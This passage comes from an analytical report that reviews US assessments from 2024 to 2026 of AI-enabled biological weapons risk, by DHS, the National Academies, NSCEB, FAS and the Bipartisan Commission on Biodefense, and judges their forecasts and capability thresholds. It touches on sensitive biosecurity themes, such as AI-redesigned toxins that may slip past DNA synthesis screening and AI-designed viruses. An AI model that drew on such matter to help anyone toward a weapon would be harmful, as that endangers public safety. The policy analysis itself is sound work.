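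The next edition covered the year to the end of September 2025, judging by the scope note in Small Wars Journal's *2025 Homeland Threat Assessment by the Department of Homeland Security* (2025). It named domestic extremists and criminals as most likely to carry out a CBRN attack, according to *DHS 2024 Homeland Threat Assessment*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals. Such people would probably gain more from a chatbot than from a design tool. This ranking of possible attackers does not give the probability of an attack.

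After the longer 2024 report came out, a department spokesperson told Nextgov that the weapons office would build AI analysis into its existing risk assessments. The public has seen little of the results. As of January 2026, the department had still not published its next Homeland Threat Assessment, although a journalist had obtained a copy. Raw Story's *Shock as leaked doc shows Trump's DHS considers Americans nation's 'main threat'* described the assessment's main new theme as terrorism driven by economic grievances.

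### How the National Academies approached the question

A National Academies committee held three public meetings between August and October 2024. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) examines only what AI tools trained on biological data can do and how much they add to what scientists can do without them. The committee said it used no classified information and did not make a threat assessment, because that would also require judging people's intentions.

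The committee examined three tasks in order of difficulty: designing single molecules such as toxins, modifying existing pathogens, and designing new viruses. Separating these tasks is useful because public debate often treats "AI-designed biology" as one ability. A tool that designs proteins well may be useless for designing an organism, which has to reproduce and whose many proteins have to work together.

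The findings describe the tools available at the time and are not forecasts, so later progress cannot make them false, though it may limit how long they remain a good guide to policy. A week after publication, one committee member wrote in the newsletter The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian" as people were claiming.

### Toxins and other single molecules

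The committee found that available AI tools could design simple biological molecules and design or redesign toxins. This was the only task it found AI could already do. It warned that some of the resulting designs might escape nucleic acid synthesis screening, but it expected any harm to stay local and not reach epidemic scale. A toxin can poison the people exposed to it, but it does not reproduce and spread to others.

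A useful molecule has to meet many requirements at once, and the tools could not yet satisfy all of them. They could control a protein's shape well but could not fully predict how it would move and behave inside a cell. Anyone who wanted to use such a design would still have to make and test it in a well-equipped laboratory. The committee therefore wanted officials to watch for, among other developments, a tool whose designs no longer needed laboratory testing.

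The main change since then is that a general-purpose AI model can run the design process by itself. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) describes how Claude, working autonomously, designed new proteins that bind to a chosen target, and how experiments confirmed that they worked. The task was within the limits the committee had described. But the committee had also written that misusing design tools took some expertise, and a model that can do the design work weakens that barrier. Researchers still tested the proteins in a laboratory, so the sign the committee had named did not appear.

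### Changes to known pathogens

On the second task, the committee concluded that tools might be able to model very specific features connected with virulence (how severe a disease an organism causes), but could not reliably predict the overall effect of a change. Traits like virulence depend on many interactions within the organism, on the host and on evolution, and they can shift over time.

The committee thought the main thing missing was data. Models need examples that connect genetic sequences with measured traits, and the available collections were small, inconsistent and full of errors. By comparison, about 200,000 protein structures, which laboratories had worked out over decades, were available to train AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Even for the virus that causes Covid-19, with more than 15 million deposited sequences, scientists had measured the relevant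 traits for only a small fraction.

Medicine is a good test of this argument because medical researchers have strong reasons to share their successes. Scientists alter certain harmless viruses to deliver gene therapies, and they have unusually good data on these viruses. According to the National Academies, even with this data, designers could not get the result they wanted in one attempt, so they used AI to generate many candidates and narrowed them down through repeated rounds of testing.

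The committee made a more ambitious argument from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start can lead to a very different outcome, and the committee suggested that viral evolution might remain unpredictable even with the best AI and the fastest computers. This is a weaker reason for comfort than the lack of data, because even if chaos limits prediction, current methods may not be close to that limit. Weather is chaotic too, yet forecasters predict it well a few days ahead, and computers have greatly improved their forecasts.

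For this task, officials were to watch for models that could accurately predict how easily a pathogen spreads and how it causes disease, and for datasets that would make such models possible. By December 2026, no public result had clearly shown that a model could make such predictions. This is only moderate evidence that the limit still holds, because a responsible scientist who crossed it might not publish, and a state weapons programme certainly would not.

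### New viruses

The National Academies committee wrote in its summary that no available tool could design a virus from scratch and that no known dataset would be enough to train such a tool. It judged that developments leading to this ability would be the most significant way AI could increase the risk of an epidemic or pandemic.

In its formal conclusion, which was narrower than that summary, the committee stated that AI tools could not be used to design and then build agents that replicate, spread and have epidemic or pandemic potential. An AI-designed virus that infects only bacteria would contradict the summary but not the formal conclusion, because such a virus does not cause disease in people.

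This is roughly what happened. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, a paper by King, Driscoll and colleagues, appeared in September 2025, six months after the committee's report. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria. *PhageBench* (2026), a study of how well language models understand bacteriophage genomes, cites the paper. The Stanford virus reported in August 2026 was also a bacteriophage.

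The limit in the summary therefore held only briefly, at least for a simple case. The summary may still be correct if "from scratch" excludes designs modeled on a natural virus. But a policymaker who read in March 2025 that no tool could design a virus would reasonably have been surprised in September. The committee could have avoided this by stating separately what it expected for viruses that do not infect people.

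In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reported that no published study had yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that was confirmed to work in experiments. The review judged that the barriers to turning a design into a physical organism were shrinking because of better biological models, more automated laboratories and experiments whose results feed directly into the next design. It gave no date by which those barriers might disappear.

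### The signs to watch for

The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy rather than trying to predict when AI would overcome the limits it had identified. Under this strategy, officials decide in advance what they will do if a particular dataset or ability appears. For example, if scientists established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, officials would test whether AI models could predict or design virulence. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, officials would assess the risk of weapons development.

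Agreeing on a trigger has an advantage over forecasting a date, because a government can act whenever the trigger occurs. A government that expects a danger in 2030 may do nothing if it arrives in 2026. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post by a University of Virginia author, praised the strategy as a pragmatic alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks.

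The committee's chapter on biological design lists four abilities that officials should monitor. By December 2026 they had developed unevenly.

| Development to monitor | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models that accurately predict how a pathogen spreads and causes disease | No clear demonstration |
| AI design of infectious agents that fully replicate | Achieved for viruses that infect bacteria, with no published case for a human pathogen |
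| Designs that need no laboratory testing | Not reached, since researchers still confirm designs by experiment |
| Better automated laboratories run by AI | Rapid progress, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* |

The committee had therefore named the development that occurred, but it is less clear that it had named an early sign of it. The first public sign was the achievement itself. The committee had called data the leading indicator of new abilities, and its two example datasets linked viral sequences to virulence and to the spread of disease. Such datasets would be sensible places to look for early warning about human pathogens, but not about viruses that infect bacteria, since those viruses have no human patients to study.

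Even so, the trigger should have prompted some action. The AI-designed bacteriophages came close to the committee's example of a model that "predictably" generates new viruses able to replicate, although "predictably" is arguable because a team may have to test many designs to find one that works. The committee had addressed the strategy to the Defense Department and to the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommended that CAISI begin evaluating the most advanced biological design tools. This suggests that such testing was not yet routine, so a model could meet the trigger without anyone being responsible for noticing.

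### The decision to leave out chatbots

The committee's most debatable choice was to exclude general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It covered language models trained or adapted on biological data, and it considered how general models might one day help users operate other tools. But it did not assess what a chatbot could teach a beginner, one of the main worries behind the executive order.

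The National Academies committee wrote that making and testing a biological agent remained a bottleneck, and that the abilities of biological AI models did not affect the bottleneck in physical production. This is mostly fair for design tools, although the committee itself observed that better designs can reduce the number of laboratory tests. Language models, however, may help with production by troubleshooting experiments. The committee did not study whether AI in general can help with production, so its report is not evidence that it cannot.

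The committee had good reason to focus on tools trained on biological data. Its task concerned those tools, and it noted that most earlier risk studies had concentrated on chatbots, while almost none had tested design tools. Covering both subjects would probably have produced a shallower report on the less familiar one. The sponsors had also asked for a balanced account of benefits and risks, so the news release *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) began with how the country could gain from AI in biotechnology.

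That reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now. The two kinds of AI have become harder to separate, because Claude can design proteins and coding agents can rebuild design tools from published papers. NTI likewise reported in 2026 that coding agents had matured in ways that lower the barriers to computational biology. A review begun today that excluded general-purpose models would miss one of the main ways people use the specialised tools.

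The DHS report discussed language models, but it relied mostly on consultation and came out before models outperformed experts on practical virology questions. Together, the DHS and National Academies reviews gave the government a detailed technical account of biological design tools but a much thinner one of chatbots.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

According to R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 policy goals. Most of the plan is about speeding up innovation, building infrastructure and competing with China, but a short passage on biosecurity warns that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens and other biological molecules.

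The plan's wording is close to that of the DHS report, although the new administration had rescinded the order that produced that report. The passage uses "could" and gives no date or probability. In an adjoining passage on testing advanced models, the administration wrote that the most powerful systems may pose new national security risks "in the near future", including the development of biological weapons. This is more urgent than Homeland Security's "over time", but nobody can check it without an end date. The plan does not explain what evidence made the administration think the danger was near.

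The AI Action Plan calls for every institution that receives federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and for this to be enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed this in its *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* as one of the center's own main recommendations. The Trump and Biden administrations had much the same policy on this point. The guide traced the funding requirement through Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025, back to Biden's rescinded order.

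The National Academies committee had warned that redesigned toxins might get past order screening and had called for more research on better methods. CSIS expected that screening against lists of known threats would probably fail to detect AI-generated agents over time. An institution could therefore comply with the plan's rule and still buy from a supplier whose screening was out of date.

An executive order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the existing screening framework. As of July 2026, CRS could not determine whether the office had done so.

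## The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) nearly two years before President Biden commissioned the Homeland Security and National Academies reviews. In an April 2025 report, the commission warned that the United States had three years to act in its competition with China. It also warned about biological weapons in the report's opening chapters, but gave no date for that threat. Its staff had written in 2024 that chatbots did not significantly increase the danger of such weapons.

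### Mandate and method

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022 set up the commission as an independent body in the legislative branch, with 12 members, including four sitting members of Congress (Congressional Research Service, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, 2025). Congress asked it to review how advances in biotechnology and related technologies would affect national defence. The topics ranged from global competitiveness and workforce training to the risks of military use, so biological weapons were only a small part of its remit.

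NSCEB narrowed that part further in its *Interim Report* (2023). It wrote that other advisory groups had already done extensive work on defence against biological weapons, and that it would concentrate on how new technologies might raise or lower the barriers to making them.

By November 2023 the commission had contacted about 340 organisations, just over half of them companies or industry associations. By its final report it had held more than 1,800 consultations, visited sites across the country, met foreign officials, and reviewed classified and unclassified material. These methods are good for learning what holds back biotechnology companies, but they can't measure how much a chatbot helps a beginner. As with the British forecast of 2023, readers cannot tell which judgments depend on the classified material.

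The commission's documents differ in authority. The January 2024 interim report was mainly a research plan with some early legislative proposals. Four short white papers on AI and biotechnology, written by staff with input from the commissioners, followed that month. The first three carry a note that they do not necessarily represent the commission's official position, and the fourth describes its policy options as ideas the commission was considering. The final report, originally due in December 2024, contains the commissioners' own conclusions. Since releasing it, the commission has mostly promoted its recommendations and published studies of particular industries.

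### Who gains from which tool

In the white paper *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), NSCEB staff assessed the risks of combining AI with biotechnology, which the commission calls "AIxBio." They separated language models from biological design tools, as most official assessments do, and considered beginners and experts separately for each. They also advised policymakers to consider the user's intentions, while admitting that these are hard to determine.

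| User | Risk from language models | Risk from biological design tools |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | May wrongly believe they know enough to make a weapon | None of concern at the time, because the tools were out of reach |
| Expert | None of concern at the time | More harmful pathogens, designs that evade screening or detection, and a small chance of accidental harm |

Nearly all the risk is therefore in the box for experts with design tools. But the staff also listed as "advantages" some abilities that a security analyst would call risks. For experts using language models, one advantage was help with ideas for developing or dispersing new pathogens or toxins. This may be a slip in a two-page paper, but the staff wrote in the same box that there was no risk of concern.

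The staff concluded that "at this time" language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a biological weapon. They said the models provided no information beyond what was already on the internet and could not provide the extensive hands-on training that laboratory work requires.

To support the first reason, the staff cited RAND's newly published comparison of attack plans. RAND found no significant difference, but that does not prove there was no effect, and the study did not test whether anyone could carry out a plan. The staff's conclusion was still reasonable for January 2024, and they acknowledged that few studies had measured the risk.

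A more lasting problem is that the staff judged danger by whether a model provided new information. They suggested early safeguards against models producing new insights rather than presenting available information. But a beginner may gain a great deal from a model that finds the right published method, explains it and works out why an experiment failed, even if every fact is public.

### How the four judgments have aged

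The staff described the situation as of January 2024, so later events cannot prove them wrong. But parts of the paper quickly went out of date, and policymakers could have kept using it as a guide for years.

In later trials, AI helped beginners so much with written and computer-based tasks that "false confidence" no longer adequately describes what they get from language models. The staff's point about hands-on training has held up better, as the low completion rates in the Massachusetts laboratory trial suggest.

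The assessment of "none of concern" for experts with language models no longer matches the judgment of at least one leading developer, Anthropic. By 2026, it had extended its biological safeguards to cover skilled users.

Design tools have also become more accessible. The staff wrote that a chatbot that could help amateurs program an advanced design tool was "still far from a reality", though they noted that one company had already built a chat interface to its own tools for internal use. Within three years, coding agents could rebuild design tools from published papers, and Claude could design proteins by itself. Lack of programming skill is now a much weaker barrier, though this does not show that a beginner could turn a dangerous design into a working organism.

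The warning about experts with design tools remains the most relevant of the four. Scientists have since used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, but no published study has reported a working human pathogen designed this way.

### A breakthrough "in the near future"

The staff came closest to a forecast in the other white papers. The National Academies reprinted all four papers in *Workshop Background Reading* (2024) for a workshop in April 2024. In the paper on policy options, the staff wrote that the rapid advance of AI in biotechnology made a breakthrough, which they called a "ChatGPT moment" for biological design tools, "likely in the near future".

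The staff's introductory paper had described the breakthrough as one or more models that would revolutionise all of biotechnology and make the development of drugs, foods and industrial chemicals faster and more accessible to industry experts. Such a breakthrough would first affect the danger posed by experts, and whether it would help untrained people is a separate question.

The staff forecast that a "ChatGPT moment" was likely in the near future. "Likely" suggests a probability, but "near future" has no agreed length. In April 2025 the commission still described the moment as yet to come. If the staff meant within a year, and "likely" is set at the midpoint of the range US intelligence agencies use for the word, the forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.46, worse than the 0.25 for a guess of 50 per cent. If they meant within five years, it is too early to judge. The commission was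 more confident in its final report, writing that the biotechnology revolution was certain to arrive, but it again gave no date.

The staff proposed, among other policies, that the intelligence agencies publish a yearly unclassified assessment of future risks from AI and biotechnology, with a classified annex if necessary. This would have produced better forecasts, but the Annual Threat Assessments of 2025 and 2026 contain no such analysis.

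### The joint response of April 2024

*Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) is a joint comment from the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biological programme, and the Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs at Texas A&M University. The four organisations supported most of the commission's ideas. They strongly agreed that the country needed independent risk assessments of AI models and a consortium through which government, industry and universities could share information. They also backed the yearly intelligence assessment, but pointed out that assessing a risk does not reduce it.

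Their main criticism was that the commission had not separated the risk of a pandemic from lesser dangers. They wanted priority given to AI capabilities that make it easier to bring back viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories, or to create new or enhanced agents that could start a pandemic. If the government concentrated on this small set of risks, they argued, the vast majority of work on AI and biotechnology could go ahead unobstructed.

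Hopkins and colleagues also wanted the government to act earlier. The commission had mentioned DNA screening and wastewater monitoring, which work only once someone orders genetic material or a disease is spreading. The four organisations wanted mandatory tests of highly capable AI models before release as well. They thought guidance on what computer code to publish would come too late, because scientists usually share their results with collaborators long before publication. They were also unsure whether any government agency had authority to audit a model or act if it proved dangerous.

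The four organisations also disagreed with the commission about the role of competition. The commission's staff wanted to compare American and foreign progress so that officials could set safety rules without giving up an advantage. The organisations accepted that such comparisons were useful, but thought the rules should aim mainly to protect the public from the worst outcomes.

The four organisations disagreed with the staff about priorities. They did not challenge the staff's judgment that chatbots added little risk at the time, and they gave no date or probability of their own. They asked for controls on new datasets about how viruses spread and escape immunity. A year later, the National Academies committee identified data of this general kind as an early sign of dangerous design abilities.

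### The three-year window

The NSCEB opens its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), by stating that China is quickly rising to dominance in biotechnology and that the United States must act within three years to remain competitive or risk a setback from which it might never recover. Three years from the report's publication is April 2028.

The commission supported its concern with figures on research and industry. In 2010, American researchers published 45 per cent of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology and Chinese researchers 13 per cent. By 2023, the American share was 7 per cent and the Chinese share 60 per cent. Companies based in China launched 3 per cent of new clinical drug trials in 2013 and 28 per cent in 2023. These changes explain why the commission, which had still considered the United States ahead in its interim report, now thought it was falling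 behind in key areas, but they don't explain why the limit should be three years instead of two or six.

In NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026), published in February, the chair and vice chair repeated that policymakers had been given three years to avoid ceding the lead to China. They added that China was moving faster than they had expected, but did not set an earlier deadline.

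The warning will be hard to assess even in 2028 because it is conditional on American inaction, and the commission did not define how much action would be enough. Its main recommendation was that the government spend at least $15 billion over five years. According to an NSCEB newsletter (2026), 26 legislative provisions that at least partly reflected the commission's recommendations had become law by 1 June 2026. This shows the commission's influence on Congress but not whether the gap with China has narrowed. If the United States is still competitive in April 2028, the commission could credit those laws, while a critic could argue that the danger had been exaggerated.

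The commission's legal authority expires on 31 December 2026 (NSCEB, 2026), about 16 months before the window closes, so the commission will not be able to give its own verdict then.

### The other dates in the final report

The executive summary and introduction contain these dated statements about the future:

| Date | Statement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | The United States must have acted to remain competitive in biotechnology | Deadline |
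| 2030 | Most people in the world will have eaten, worn, used or been treated with a product of emerging biotechnology | Forecast |
| End of the decade | More than a third of traditional manufacturing industries will use biological manufacturing extensively | Estimate from another source |
| 2030 | The government should have spent at least $15 billion on the sector | Recommendation |
| 2035 | Biological manufacturing will bring production of critical chemicals to the United States | Forecast |
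| 2040s | Accurate biological sensors will monitor people's health | Forecast |
| 2045 | Fewer people will die of heart disease, thanks to cell therapy and printed organs | Forecast |
| 2049 | China aims to have a world-class military, partly through biotechnology | Another country's goal |
| 2050s | Robots will use biology to mine the Moon and Mars | Forecast |

None of these forecasts concerns a biological attack, and none had reached its target date by December 2026. The forecast for 2030 may already be close to true, because engineered crops are widespread and the commission counts messenger RNA vaccines as biotechnology. The forecast for heart disease lacks a baseline, so it is unclear whether the total number of deaths must fall or only the death rate.

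The commission named a decade for mining in space but, in these chapters, did not name one for the arrival of AI-assisted biological weapons. Medical and industrial forecasts are not necessarily easier to make, so the difference probably reflects the report's purpose, which was to persuade Congress to invest in an industry. Of the 18 priority recommendations in the summary, only one is mainly about safe, secure and responsible research.

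### What the commission wrote about biological attack

NSCEB wrote that the theoretical capabilities of states and other groups "could be orders of magnitude more powerful" than those of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which by 1987 was producing more than 5,000 tons of anthrax a year. It asked readers to imagine an adversary that engineers new lethal pathogens or toxins that nobody can trace. It also warned that biotechnology "supercharged by AI" could give adversaries the means to cause chaos. These statements are all conditional, and none includes a probability or date.

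The commission was firmer about China, writing that it had "every reason to believe" the Chinese Communist Party would weaponise biotechnology. As evidence, it cited genetic surveillance of the Uyghurs, the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, and Chinese plans to combine human and machine abilities in the armed forces. Elsewhere in the summary, it imagined China withholding a cancer drug during a crisis over Taiwan. "Weaponise" therefore covers much more than the use of pathogens, and the examples give little support to a forecast of biological attack.

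The commission gave no date for wider access, writing only that people would "soon" be able to engineer biology as easily as they now use computers, which once required special coding skills. It did not mention weapons there, but if the prediction came true, many more people would have the technical ability to cause harm. The Massachusetts trial, which began two months after the report came out, showed that biology was not that easy in mid-2025. Because the commission set no date, it can still say that the time has yet to come.

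The commission cited three examples of rapid change: AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, an AI-generated drug, and the cost of reading a human genome, which has fallen from hundreds of millions of dollars to less than $1,000. They show that biotechnology is advancing and becoming cheaper, but they do not measure how much these advances would help someone trying to make a weapon. Two of the three also concern tools for specialists. The classified material may contain more direct evidence, but the public text does not identify any.

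The commission connected the two warnings by arguing that mastery of biotechnology is the best deterrent to biological weapons, because a country that leads the field can better prevent, detect and respond to an attack. This is plausible for vaccines, treatments and sensors. It is less convincing for prevention, since a small group could misuse an American design tool as easily as a Chinese one. Faster progress could also give attackers new abilities before defences against them are ready. The four organisations had objected to basing safety policy mainly on competition because a country could outcompete China and still face a greater risk of attack.

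### Later copies and later work

The copy of the report that NSCEB posted in July 2026 still has April 2025 on its cover. Its opening pages have the same wording as the copy posted in September 2025, including the three-year window, the dated forecasts and the question of what would happen if an adversary engineered pathogens. The commission left these warnings unchanged while the evidence about AI changed, so the July 2026 copy should not be read as a fresh assessment.

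Most of the commission's later work has been about industry and China. The titles on its *News & Resources* page up to November 2026 include analyses of critical minerals and fertiliser, but none names AI-enabled attacks. In June the commission announced an analysis of how China was using strategies from the commission's own 2025 plan to advance its biotechnology sector. The strategies may be similar, but China need not have copied the plan, since the commission had itself written that China had treated biotechnology as a priority for 20 years.

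The commission continued to support biosecurity legislation. Its June 2026 newsletter publicised an open letter in which 69 leaders in AI and national security, including the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked Congress to make nucleic acid synthesis screening mandatory. The four organisations had made the same request two years earlier. The newsletter also highlighted Senators Cotton and Klobuchar's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which reflects parts of the commission's recommendation on safe research. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, which covers events up to at least July 2026, reports that the United States still had no single biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond the rules for certain listed agents and toxins.

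### The Federation of American Scientists' findings

In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, brought together more than 50 experts in Washington. Commission officials took part. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*, published in January 2026, summarises the discussion and cites the commission's white paper on risk. The federation had also co-signed the 2024 response, so its findings are not an independent check on the commission's work.

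The first finding was that AI is changing biological risk by lowering barriers for less skilled people and raising the limit of what sophisticated ones can attempt. This finding gives language models a larger role than the commission's staff had given them 17 months earlier. Participants disagreed about how large the effect was. Some stressed that the need for hands-on skill, variability in experiments and poor data still hold people back, and the federation concluded that many of the most serious routes to harm "remain speculative".

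The second finding was that testing had fallen behind the models. One participant observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used AI models from 2022. The federation, for example, was still citing the commission's own white paper two years after publication. Participants warned against assuming that impressive answers amount to real ability or that current obstacles will last.

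Two weeks after the meeting, researchers in Massachusetts began the kind of experiment the participants wanted, using the latest models available, which shortened the delay considerably. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a permanent government programme that would measure uplift quickly and repeat the tests as models change. Forecasters could then check their predictions against a series of results rather than a single trial.

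The third finding was that governments and companies could reduce the risk without first settling how large it was. The participants favoured several layers of defence: limits on what AI models will do, screening of DNA orders, early detection of outbreaks, and preparation for an attack that gets through. Each layer can fail; BioWatch, an American system for detecting biological agents released in cities, has struggled with false alarms set off by natural microbes.

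The federation's report gives no date or probability for an AI-assisted attack. In one of its background papers, Yong-Bee Lim cautioned that predictions about new technologies tend to follow cycles of hype, in which attention and funding surge and then collapse. Lim wrote that policymakers should keep up steady work on disease monitoring and AI safety tests throughout these cycles. Lim also argued that intent matters as much as capability, so a forecast of attacks needs evidence about what governments and groups want to do as well as what AI would let them do.

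## The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2024 to 2026

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a privately funded panel of former senior officials and politicians, founded in 2014. Despite its name, it is not a government body and has no legal powers. It covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as biological attacks. The commission discussed AI briefly in its main report of 2024 and devoted a separate document to it in 2026. In both, it described the danger as already present but gave no date or probability for an attack.

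### A private panel with influence in Congress

In 2024 the Hudson Institute, a non-profit think tank in Washington, was the fiscal sponsor of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which means it handled the commission's donations. The commission has since moved to the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank.

Part of the commission's influence comes from its members' careers. Seven of the eight commissioners named in *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), its main report on the subject, had served in Congress. They included former senator Joe Lieberman, a founding co-chair who died shortly before the report came out, and Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security. The commission also writes advice that legislators can use, often naming the law to amend and the official to put in charge.

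Some of the commission's earlier advice has become policy. It called for a national biodefense strategy in 2015, and the first Trump administration published one in 2018. In 2020 Congress required a yearly analysis of federal biodefense spending, which the commission had also proposed. This is the commission's own account of its influence, and other groups may have wanted the same measures, but this record still gives members of Congress a reason to read its next report.

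The commission also cited Covid-19 as proof that its first Blueprint, published in 2015, had not been alarmist. The pandemic supports the commission's warning that the country was unprepared for a serious outbreak, but it is not evidence of how likely a biological attack is or how much AI would help an attacker.

### AI in the 2024 Blueprint

The 2024 Blueprint has 36 recommendations, divided into 185 action items. One recommendation, with three action items, is about the risks of combining AI with the life sciences. The discussion around it takes up about two of the main text's 146 pages.

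The commission also mentioned AI briefly elsewhere. In the chapter on threats, it listed AI among the technologies making it easier to turn modified organisms into weapons. It added that AI analysis of large biological datasets "could" lead to more potent weapons than anyone had imagined. In other passages, it described AI as useful, for instance for examining suspicious mail or speeding up the approval of medicines.

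The AI passages received little attention. Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024) covered the Blueprint's warning about microbes brought back from space but did not mention AI.

The commission nevertheless used strong wording, writing that it was "now possible" to use openly available AI and large language models to help develop new pathogens and biological weapons. Three months earlier, staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk. The head of Homeland Security's weapons office said three months after the biodefense commission's statement that AI had not yet made a biological threat easier to create.

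The Blueprint offers little evidence for going further than they did. Its example is a 2022 paper in which researchers found that an AI model for drug discovery could also propose compounds for chemical weapons. That model was not a chatbot, and a compound is much simpler than an organism. For the claim that AI can help at every step of engineering biology, the commission cited a 2020 article by John T. O'Brien and Cassidy Nelson, published more than two years before ChatGPT was released. O'Brien appears to be the commission's research principal, so the article was not independent support for its views.

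The sentence is hard to refute because even a chatbot that summarises a textbook could be said to "help". As a claim about uplift, no one had shown it to be true by April 2024. RAND had recently found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a chatbot. The evidence for the commission's claim grew stronger later that year, when models began to produce workable laboratory protocols.

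In these passages, the commission came closest to a forecast about AI when it said that bad actors "may soon" be able to design, build and test a pathogen without any hands-on work. It did not define "soon", and because it said "may", the statement could not be proven wrong even if it had included a date. The commission also described all three steps as happening *in silico*, meaning inside a computer, although nobody can build a physical organism there. It was probably referring to cloud labs, which it had discussed just before.

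By December 2026, the design step had advanced the furthest, but researchers still had to test designs by experiment to confirm them. No publicly known attacker had carried out all three steps in this way, though the commission could fairly reply that the period it meant by "soon" had not yet ended.

The Blueprint does give a date in its opening passage, an invented speech by a congressional chair investigating an attack on 4 July 2025 in which a genetically modified virus kills at least 280,000 Americans. No such attack took place, but the commission had presented the speech as hypothetical, so it is not a failed prediction. AI plays no part in the story. The chair describes long-standing failures, such as poor intelligence, slow detection and a lack of medical supplies.

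The commission was most confident when it grouped attacks and pandemics together, writing that the question was "not if, but when" the country would face another biological event. Another pandemic is close to certain in the long run, so the statement will almost certainly come true even if nobody ever carries out a major attack.

The commission gives no probabilities, partly because of how it works. For the Blueprint, it reviewed earlier research, held four meetings and interviewed experts, but used no quantitative methods. None of its public meetings from 2017 to 2023 had AI in the title. The report contains no classified information, so its claims about AI do not rest on secret evidence.

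### Criticism of the intelligence agencies

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense also criticised the US intelligence agencies' public reporting. It counted four sentences on the biological threat in their 2023 assessment, compared with many paragraphs on other threats, and said the subject appeared to be an afterthought. It wanted the Director of National Intelligence to appoint a manager for biological threats and to treat biological weapons programmes as a separate intelligence topic.

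The complaint was fair, and it also applied to AI. But a longer passage would not have helped much without a probability or date, which the agencies' existing statement also lacked.

The commission's own AI recommendation was for Congress to direct an existing committee of federal agencies to identify the risks where AI meets the life sciences, build a framework for assessing them and submit assessments every year. These might have been better because a yearly series would have let readers see which judgments changed as the models improved. The commission did not ask the committee to use probabilities, however.

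### The meeting of 4 June 2026

Two years later the commission held a day-long meeting on AI. According to the programme, the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026), the meeting would examine how AI models and biological design tools "may" speed up the development of biological weapons, and how AI changes the threat from states, terrorist groups and people acting alone.

The programme had four panels:

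- Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic were to discuss what safety tests had revealed and how the companies' safeguards work.
- Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, John Parachini of RAND and Ryan Ritterson, formerly of the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, were to discuss how AI changes attackers' calculations.
- A panel on defences was to look beyond DNA screening, at control of access to AI tools, security in laboratories and supply chains, and early warning.
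- Jonas Sandbrink, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Lala Qadir of Microsoft were to discuss computing infrastructure and whether outside evaluators can see enough of the risk.

None of the announced panel topics was timing. The meeting was open to the public but not livestreamed, and the Atlantic Council promised a recording later. The document the commission published in July does not quote any witnesses or include any estimate of when AI might enable an attack, so readers cannot tell from it what the witnesses expected or whether they disagreed.

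At least two of the listed speakers, Sandbrink and Esvelt, had disagreed before. Sandbrink had pointed out that the 2023 classroom exercise on chatbots, which Esvelt helped to run, lacked a comparison group. That disagreement was about evidence rather than dates and concerned much weaker models, so it is a poor guide to what either thought in 2026. It does suggest that a summary of the witnesses' views would have been worth publishing.

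### AI becomes the sixteenth priority

On 7 July 2026 the commission published *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense*. The Apollo Program is the commission's 2021 plan to end pandemics within a decade through new technology, at a cost of about $10 billion a year. The plan had 15 technology priorities, from vaccines to protective equipment, and the update added AI as the sixteenth. This was the first addition since the programme began, according to HSToday's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort*.

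| | Blueprint, April 2024 | Apollo update, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Space given to AI | One recommendation of 36 and about two pages of discussion | The whole document, four pages and notes |
| Claim about language models | People can use them to help develop new pathogens | They provide "meaningful technical guidance" on engineering pathogens |
| Time horizon | "Now" for some abilities, "may soon" for others | "Now", with no forecast of an attack |
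| Main evidence | Articles from 2020 and 2022 | Uplift trials without a citation, and a 2025 paper on DNA screening |
| Main proposal | A federal committee to assess the risks | Investment in AI for defence and in testing AI models |

The update changed the commission's emphasis more than its claim, since the commission had already used the present tense about language models in 2024. The commission did use more sweeping language in its introduction to the update, *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), writing that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape".

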